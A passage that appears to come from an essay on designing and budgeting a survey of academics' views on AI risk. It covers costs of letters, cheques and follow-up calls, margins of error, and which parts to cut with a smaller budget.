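| Collecting names and addresses | 100,000 × $0.50 | $50,000 |
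| Printing and posting letters | 12,320 × $3 | $37,000 |
| Cash in the letters | 12,320 × $6 on average | $74,000 |
| Telephone calls and courier letters | 3,080 × $25 | $77,000 |
| $50 cheques that people cash | About 1,150 × $50 | $57,000 |
| Total | | $295,000 |

The figure for cheques relies on Wiant's trial, in which 84% of those who completed the questionnaire cashed the cheque but only 6% of those who didn't respond did. Sending 3,080 cheques would therefore cost much less than $154,000. With 3,696 answers, the whole survey would cost about $80 per answer. ESPAI offered $50 per respondent in 2023, so its payments alone could have reached $139,000.

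A team with a quarter of the money should first give up separate results for each discipline. It could invite 3,080 people in proportion to the disciplines' sizes and collect names from a random quarter of the universities, which would cut the cost to about $74,000. The overall margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, or slightly more if colleagues at the same university tend to think alike. The margin for an average discipline would be about 13 points, too wide for a useful estimate of what physicists or economists think.

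The team should cut the topic and sponsor experiments next. With a quarter of the invitations, chance could produce gaps of up to 8 points, so the experiments would miss most plausible effects. The team should then name the topic briefly to everyone and have a university with no known position on AI risk send the letters. It can keep the payment experiment, since it has to send some money anyway.

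The follow-up is worth funding, even though it takes up nearly half of the full budget and produces only a third of the answers. Without it, the team would still have 308 answers per discipline and a margin of error of less than 6 points. But in the example of the chemists, the team would report that 40% were concerned, without knowing that the best estimate was 24%.
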